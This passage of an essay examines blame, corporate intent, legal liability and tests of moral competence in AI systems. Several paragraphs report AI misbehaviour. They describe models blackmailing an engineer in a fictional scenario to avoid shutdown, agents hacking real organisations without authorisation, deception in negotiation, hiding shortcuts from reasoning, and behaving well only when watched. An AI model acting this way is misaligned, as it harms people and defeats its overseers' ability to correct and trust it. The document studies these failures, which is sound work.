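Here δ is how much the act raised the probability of harm compared with the alternative, c is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent, and N determines how much that extra cost reduces the blame. If the alternative would have cut the chance of a death from 1 to 0.2, δ is 0.8. If it would also have cost the agent 25 more and N is 100, the blame is 0.8 × (1 − 25/100) = 0.6.

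The probabilities needn't be the ones the agent believed. A doctor who hasn't read a drug's warnings may honestly think it safe, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probability the doctor should have had. The same reasoning would apply to a developer who had never tested a model.

An objective standard has its own difficulty, because negligence normally covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will argue that a harm was unforeseeable because the program caused it in some new or obscure way, and rejects that argument. Rejecting it seems right when the kind of harm is familiar. A company that gives a program access to customers' bank accounts can foresee that customers may lose money, even if it can't foresee how.

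### How companies come to have intentions

The law has long ascribed intent to companies. Gervais and Nay describe how American courts attribute an employee's state of mind to the company the employee acts for, and sometimes add together what several employees know. Under the second approach, if one bank clerk knows that a customer withdrew $6,000 in the morning and another knows that the same customer withdrew $6,000 in the afternoon, the bank can count as knowing that the customer withdrew $12,000, though no single person knew this.

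Gervais and Nay want courts to treat AI systems similarly, as agents whose conduct is attributed to the people or firms behind them. Contract law already does this. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which programs can form a contract between two parties even if nobody reviewed the terms.

The method is harder to use for crimes, because a court can attribute a guilty state of mind only if somebody had one. A trading program might work out for itself how to manipulate a market without any employee intending this or knowing about it. Gervais and Nay oppose attributing criminal intent to the program itself, since nobody can blame or punish it in a morally meaningful way. They would ask instead whether the people who released it were reckless, meaning they consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone foresaw the particular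 scheme. A firm that deliberately avoided testing its program couldn't plead ignorance, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments. In one, a program had to build a web server while the researchers sabotaged its work with missing files, refused permissions and similar obstacles. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, and it almost never just repeated a command that had failed. In the other, programs used deception when negotiating with each other. Gervais and Nay regard persistence and adaptation as signs of purpose that courts already look for in people.

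The server experiment provides less evidence about intention than it might, because the program had an explicit task and little reason to abandon it. It would be more informative to apply Ward and colleagues' test by telling the program that a working server already exists and seeing whether it stops. But both experiments are good evidence of what firms can be expected to know. A firm that has watched its program work around every technical obstacle can't plausibly claim to be surprised when it works around a legal one.

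According to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace those people. An AI agent may have nobody in that position, and Rajagopalan argues that making it a legal person is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the problem.

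Other proposals concern the program itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would need some equivalent of the mental states those laws mention. For example, a false statement is usually fraud only if the speaker means to deceive. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest observable substitutes for courts to use in *Operational Agency*: how far a system pursues goals (for intent), what it predicts (for foresight) and how its safety measures work (for reasonable care). Evidence of goals and predictions together would cover both the results a program aims at and the side effects that the law counts as obliquely intended.

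### Recent rulings and proposals

American courts have lately paid more attention to how companies design chatbots than to what chatbots intend. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful death case, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product, which meant the company could be liable for a defective design. The court was deciding whether the claims could proceed, not whether the company was at fault. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) calls design the most immediate source of liability for AI companies. The National Law Review reports that a federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply traditional product liability standards to AI developers and make deployers liable for misuse.

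*AI and Liability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says that a German ruling could, if it stands, be devastating for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The article argues that a company shouldn't be able to honour its chatbot's statements when that suits the company and disown them otherwise. This is the same principle as in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, and applying it doesn't require a theory of what the chatbot meant.

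In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) describes the target as products that "aid or abet" crimes. The penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). Later that month, Uthmeier asked a court to restrict ChatGPT, citing incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked into other organisations' servers, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

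A person is normally guilty of aiding a crime only if they meant to help. If a chatbot gives a criminal useful advice and nobody at the company knew, legislators must either drop that requirement or decide whose state of mind counts. They could punish companies for failing to take reasonable care, but carelessness much more commonly leads to compensation than to punishment. Gervais and Nay think civil liability and regulation will often be more suitable, with criminal law as a backstop.

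### How people judge the same act by a human and a machine

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports that, overall, people judged humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Its more than 80 experiments involved 5,904 people in the United States, who read scenarios that differed only in whether a person or a machine acted.

Participants judged machines more harshly than humans in some cases but not others. They forgave a human driver more readily than a self-driving car when either swerved and hurt someone in a clear accident. When the decision was unfair, as in biased hiring, they judged the human more harshly. Hidalgo and colleagues explain this by the intentions people perceive. People tend to see either a lot of intention or very little in human actions, while their ratings for machines cluster around a middling level. A human can therefore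 have a complete excuse that a machine can't, but can also seem more malicious.

A related finding is less certain. In an earlier study by other researchers, people blamed a human for diverting a runaway train so that it killed one miner instead of four, but blamed a robot for not diverting it. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people and found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction.

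Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, looked for the cause of the difference. They recruited 719 people in Britain and kept 625 after removing those who failed an attention check or gave every question the same answer. Participants read about "Alice", who was either a human or one of four kinds of machine, and then about nine incidents. In one, Alice digs up a grave without noticing. In another, Alice consistently gives women smaller pay rises. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each act was, and the researchers fitted the equation

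W = constant + b₁H + b₂I + b₃(H × I)

where W is wrongness, H is harm and I is intention, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.161 | 0.199 |
| Harm (b₁) | 0.204 | 0.334 |
| Intention (b₂) | 0.372 | 0.216 |
| Harm × intention (b₃) | 0.226 | 0.158 |

The last row is the interaction term, which measures how much more intention matters when the harm is greater. If a human's act does no harm, changing it from wholly unintentional to wholly intentional adds 0.372 to its wrongness. If the harm is as great as possible, the same change adds 0.372 + 0.226 = 0.598. For a machine, the figures are 0.216 and 0.374.

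For an accident with harm at 0.8 and intention at 0.1, the equation predicts a wrongness of 0.38 for a human and 0.50 for a machine. For a deliberate act that does equal harm, with intention at 0.9, it predicts 0.82 for the human and 0.77 for the machine. So participants took a machine's intentions into account, but intention made less difference to their verdict than it did for a human.

These weights describe a pattern in people's ratings and don't prove that perceived intention caused the judgements. The same participants rated wrongness and intention, and someone who already thinks an act is wrong may be quicker to call it intentional. Harm and intention accounted for about half of the variation in judgements of the human but only about 27% for the machines, so judgements of machines must depend largely on other factors.

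The researchers changed a few words in their descriptions of the machines to make Alice seem more or less capable of planning and acting, which they call agency, and of feeling, which they call experience. When Alice was described as having more agency, participants judged her more as they judged the human. The average gap between judgements of the machine and of the human, over every combination of harm and intention, was 0.0675 for low-agency machines and 0.0298 for high-agency ones. Descriptions of feeling had no consistent effect. They were linked to the weight participants gave to harm in one version of the analysis but not in another, so a small effect remains possible.

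Participants therefore seem to have assumed that the ability to plan makes intention relevant, which is closer to Semler's view of moral agency than to Véliz's. That doesn't show that Semler is right. Hidalgo and colleagues call their book "strictly positive", meaning that it describes how people judge machines, not how they should. They warn that patients may judge a diagnostic tool's mistakes more harshly than a doctor's, and so reject the tool even when it is more accurate. If the tool would save more lives, these harsher judgements are no argument against using it, even if most people share them.

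Ayres and Balkin's negligence standard depends on reasonable care, so the public's focus on outcomes does not necessarily support it. A self-driving car might hit a pedestrian while avoiding a falling tree even though its maker had taken reasonable care. The standard would then clear the maker, but many of Hidalgo's participants would still have condemned the car.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that a company could manipulate public opinion through how it describes a machine. In their equations, the predicted wrongness of a serious accident, with harm at 0.8 and intention at 0.1, falls from 0.52 to 0.42 when the machine seems to have more agency. A carmaker could therefore soften the reaction to a crash by saying that its car plans and decides, without changing how the car drives.

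## What a machine's reasons tell us about how it will act

People who share a road with a driverless car need to know how it will drive in conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose two cars each stop for all 1,000 pedestrians who step in front of them on a test track, where everyone must wear a reflective vest. One car stops because it detects people, and the other because it detects the vests. Their test records are identical, but only the first is likely to stop for a child in a dark coat.

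Programs can also make the same moral decisions for different reasons. A bank might test two programs meant to protect elderly customers from fraud and find that both block every suspicious payment. One responds to signs that someone is pressuring the customer, while the other blocks large payments to anyone the customer has never paid before. If a nephew who has received money from his aunt for years starts to threaten her, the second program will let her send him her savings.

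A program's reasons, in this practical sense, are the considerations that its decisions depend on. The bank asks about them because it can't test every payment in advance, not to work out how much moral credit a program deserves.

### Competence and how to test for it

In February 2026, Julia Haas and co-authors at Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate answers or acts, from moral competence, producing them for the reasons that make them appropriate. One co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. Some researchers have concluded that models have moral expertise, but May objects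 that nobody yet has tests for the capacity such expertise requires.

Haas and colleagues care about competence partly because they want to predict performance. If a hospital lets a model help allocate organs for transplant, the model will encounter combinations of facts that no test contained. They think evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably when many people use it.

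Such evidence is hard to get because a model can imitate moral reasoning. Its training data very probably includes the standard test questions and what experts wrote about them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that a model can't answer by predicting what people expect to hear. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother, as could happen if a man donated sperm to his infertile son's wife. A model that only matched patterns might condemn the arrangement as incest, although the usual objections to incest hardly apply.

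Moral decisions also depend on many considerations at once, and they come with details that don't matter. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose test questions with interchangeable details, some morally relevant and some not. If a question has three details of each kind, and each detail has two versions, there are 2⁶ = 64 variants. These form eight groups whose members differ only in irrelevant details, and a competent model should give the same answer to all eight questions in a group. Testers should also vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

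The remaining difficulty is moral pluralism. Norms vary between cultures and professions, so testers often can't grade every answer with the same answer key. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a model can also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. Haas and colleagues don't think cleverer questions could remove this difficulty. They suggest a global effort to write tests for particular cultures. May doubts that any current system is morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

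### Noticing what matters

Most tests of language models' moral abilities make the task easier by leaving out irrelevant details. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that ran such tests. By their count, only one gave models raw information and left them to find the moral problem in it. They compare the usual method to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. All but one of the papers scored the model's verdicts, but only three tested whether it could recognize that it needed more information.

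*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) puts irrelevant details back in. In one scenario, Ethan, a cat rescue volunteer, visits a family that wants to adopt a cat. It is a warm day, and a train goes past. Boxes cover the floors, and the three children are thin, have holes in their clothes, and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss instructs him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The scenario never mentions neglect, so a reader has to notice that the children may need help more than the cat does.

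Kilov and colleagues first gave 12 published scenarios to six models and to members of the public. They asked what mattered, how much, why, what to do and what else would be worth knowing. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. Then the researchers repeated the experiment with 12 new scenarios like Ethan's and 586 judges. From the comparisons they calculated a score β for each model, with the public's score set at zero, so that

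P(a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The table gives β for the question of what mattered. A dash means that the model did not differ significantly from the public.

| Model | Published scenarios | New, cluttered scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | – |
| o1 | 0.24 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 |
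| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

By this formula, a judge had about a 53% chance of preferring Claude's answer on the published scenarios, but only a 41% chance on the new ones. The weakness was fairly specific, since no model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion on the new scenarios.

Clutter may not be the whole explanation, because the published scenarios could have been in the models' training data, while the new ones could not. In both experiments, Kilov and colleagues also compared the best human answer to each scenario with each model's first answer, which favored the humans. The judges didn't rate professional philosophers above the public, so either training in philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters, or the judges couldn't tell when it did. All six models are now old, and testing current ones on the same scenarios with and without the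 clutter would be more informative.

Lazar, who worked on both of these studies, has since argued that sceptics underrate the models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examined *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of dilemmas with philosophers' checklists of what a good analysis should include. Strong models had scored only about 60% to 75%. But an ordinary answer needn't mention every relevant point, and the philosophers had been asked to write checklists rather than answers. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write checklists too, the models' checklists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what was in the philosophers' and included many considerations the philosophers had left out.

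This is good evidence that the earlier scores understated models' knowledge of morality. It is weaker evidence about how well they reason, since Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 85.7% on the same task, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long enough checklist may include most of the right points even if its writer can't tell which should decide the case. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't show whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

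### The same case in different words

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, studied what models do, mostly without deciding which choices are right. They gave nine models three simulated jobs. At an industrial site, the model detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In customer support, it must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost. At a financial company, it can answer a customer's question about personal data or refer the customer to the online privacy policy. Libert and colleagues wrote each case in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran every combination 100 times.

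They scored four properties, each with a maximum of 1.

- Stability (S): rewording the case doesn't change the decision.
- Monotonicity (M): as the stakes rise, the decision stays the same or shifts in one direction, without swinging back.
- Decisiveness (D): the model doesn't choose as if it were tossing a coin.
- Pareto viability (P): if new facts mean that everyone involved wants the same option and the rules allow it, the model takes it.

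The overall score is

C = (S × M × D × P)^¼

with P counted as zero if it is negative. No model did well on all three jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the privacy question. Rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points.

These were close calls, and people might waver over them too, though Libert and colleagues didn't test people. But if the closeness alone explained the results, the model would have chosen each option about half the time, whatever the wording. A difference of 99 points means that the model almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another, so the wording determined its choice.

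Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents aren't yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values or intentions. Three scripted decisions are too little evidence for that conclusion, especially as the models often responded sensibly to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial, and 2% of the time when it was half the customer's monthly pension.

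### Teaching the reasons

If a model responds to the wrong things, its developer can try to train it to respond to better ones. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. According to Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, or to 3% when the same responses included ethical deliberation.

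Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas also improved its own conduct in the test's fictional dilemmas, even though the training looked quite unlike the test. Three million tokens of this advice improved conduct as much as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. Training on the imitations raised scores on that test but not on separate audits.

We would expect these results if the model learned from the advice which considerations matter, but learned from the imitations mainly how to behave in one kind of story. But deliberation also makes each example longer, which gives the model more to learn from. Researchers could check whether the content of the reasons matters by training another copy on equally long deliberation that is irrelevant to the choice. A model might also learn to recognise fictional dilemmas and behave well only in those.

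### Stated reasons and conduct

A model that can give good reasons may still not act on them. Snoswell and colleagues hold that models understand morality far better than they behave, and that a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them. They cite Kumar and co-authors, who reported in 2024 that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to trick out of refusing when operating a web browser. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an attack nobody had authorised.

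We can't tell from an attack like this alone whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and went ahead anyway. Investigators could ask the same model, in a separate conversation, whether such an attack would be harmful. If it said yes, it could identify the harm, but this hadn't been enough to stop it. People also do things they would call wrong, which is why employers check references instead of relying on what applicants say about honesty. Good behaviour in a later test would be hard to interpret too, because the model might have detected the test and behaved well only because it was being watched.

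Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it might help show what drives them. But *MoReBench* describes such reasoning as only partially transparent, and a model can leave things out of it. For example, if a developer penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model might learn to stop mentioning them without taking any fewer. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would then think the model's behaviour had improved.

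Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, none of which checked whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdicts. A tester can check this by changing the facts that the model cites. Suppose a model puts one patient ahead of another for a transplant and cites a better chance of survival. The tester can give both patients the same chance and ask again. If the ranking doesn't change, the stated reason wasn't needed for the verdict. It might still have been enough on its own if the model also had a second sufficient reason, such as the patient's age, so the tester should also try changing both facts together.

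### Whether a reliable disposition is enough

Even if the bank only needs a program that reliably blocks fraud, it must find out what the program's decisions depend on, whether or not it calls that disposition a motive. Learning the program's reasons would tell the bank nothing more about its conduct if the bank already knew what the program would do in every possible situation. But the bank has only a set of test results, which fit many dispositions, including both the one that responds to pressure and the one that responds to new payees.

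Reliability can also be a fault. On the privacy question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave customers the details almost every time, regardless of the wording or how sensitive the data was. Libert and colleagues found that it did so even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. When everyone wanted the same thing, it chose correctly only a little over 70% of the time, which gave it a P of 0.43. Because its other three scores were about 1, its overall score was still 0.43^¼ = 0.81, the highest of the nine models on that job.

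Openness with customers is good when they want the information and it is true. The model kept sharing information even when it was false and customers did not want it. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that training models to raise this score might make them rigid.

The sceptic can answer that the bank should look for a better disposition, one that takes account of errors and of what customers want. That is right, and such a disposition is a tendency to respond to relevant reasons, so the sceptic now disagrees with Haas and colleagues only about what to call it.

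### Whether the reasons have to work as they do in people

Some people reserve the term "moral competence" for agents that are motivated by concern for others and can be responsible for what they do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that current language models lack competence in this strong sense. But the tests that Haas and colleagues propose require only that a model's decisions change when something morally relevant changes and stay the same when something irrelevant does, so a model could pass them without being competent in the strong sense.

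One could object that a person who cares about children will notice Ethan's three without being told to look, and that a machine without concern for anyone will miss them. Cluttered scenarios can test this prediction about behaviour. If a model keeps noticing such things in unfamiliar situations and acts on them, that is enough for the people who rely on it, whether or not it cares as a person does.

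Snoswell and colleagues offer a standard that fits this approach. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, they suggest that in a society where people disagree about morality, we should ask machines to be reasonable, as we ask of one another. A reasonable agent, defined here without reference to feelings, reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes reasonable mistakes.

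Some of these requirements still need adjusting for machines. A doctor who changed moral outlook whenever an employer asked would seem to have no convictions, but a model used by hospitals in several countries may have to follow different rules in each, for instance on how much to tell a dying patient's family. Snoswell and colleagues want models to be adjustable in this way, within reasonable limits, but only 13 of the 69 papers included a test for it. To test such a model for consistency, researchers should keep the rules fixed and vary the wording. The questions need adjusting too, since all but eight of the papers used problems that a human would face. A customer-service model may have to decide every day what to do when a user and the company that deployed it want different things, a choice that few people ever face.

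The requirement to make reasonable mistakes looks more like a human prejudice, since the mistakes we find reasonable tend to be the ones we might make ourselves. Snoswell and colleagues defend it by arguing that people can guard against mistakes they can anticipate. Suppose a pharmacist makes 50 familiar kinds of error in 10,000 prescriptions, and nurses catch all but two. A program makes only five errors, but they are so strange that nobody thinks to check for them, and all five reach patients. The hospital has good reason to prefer the pharmacist, though it should prefer the program if it made only one error.
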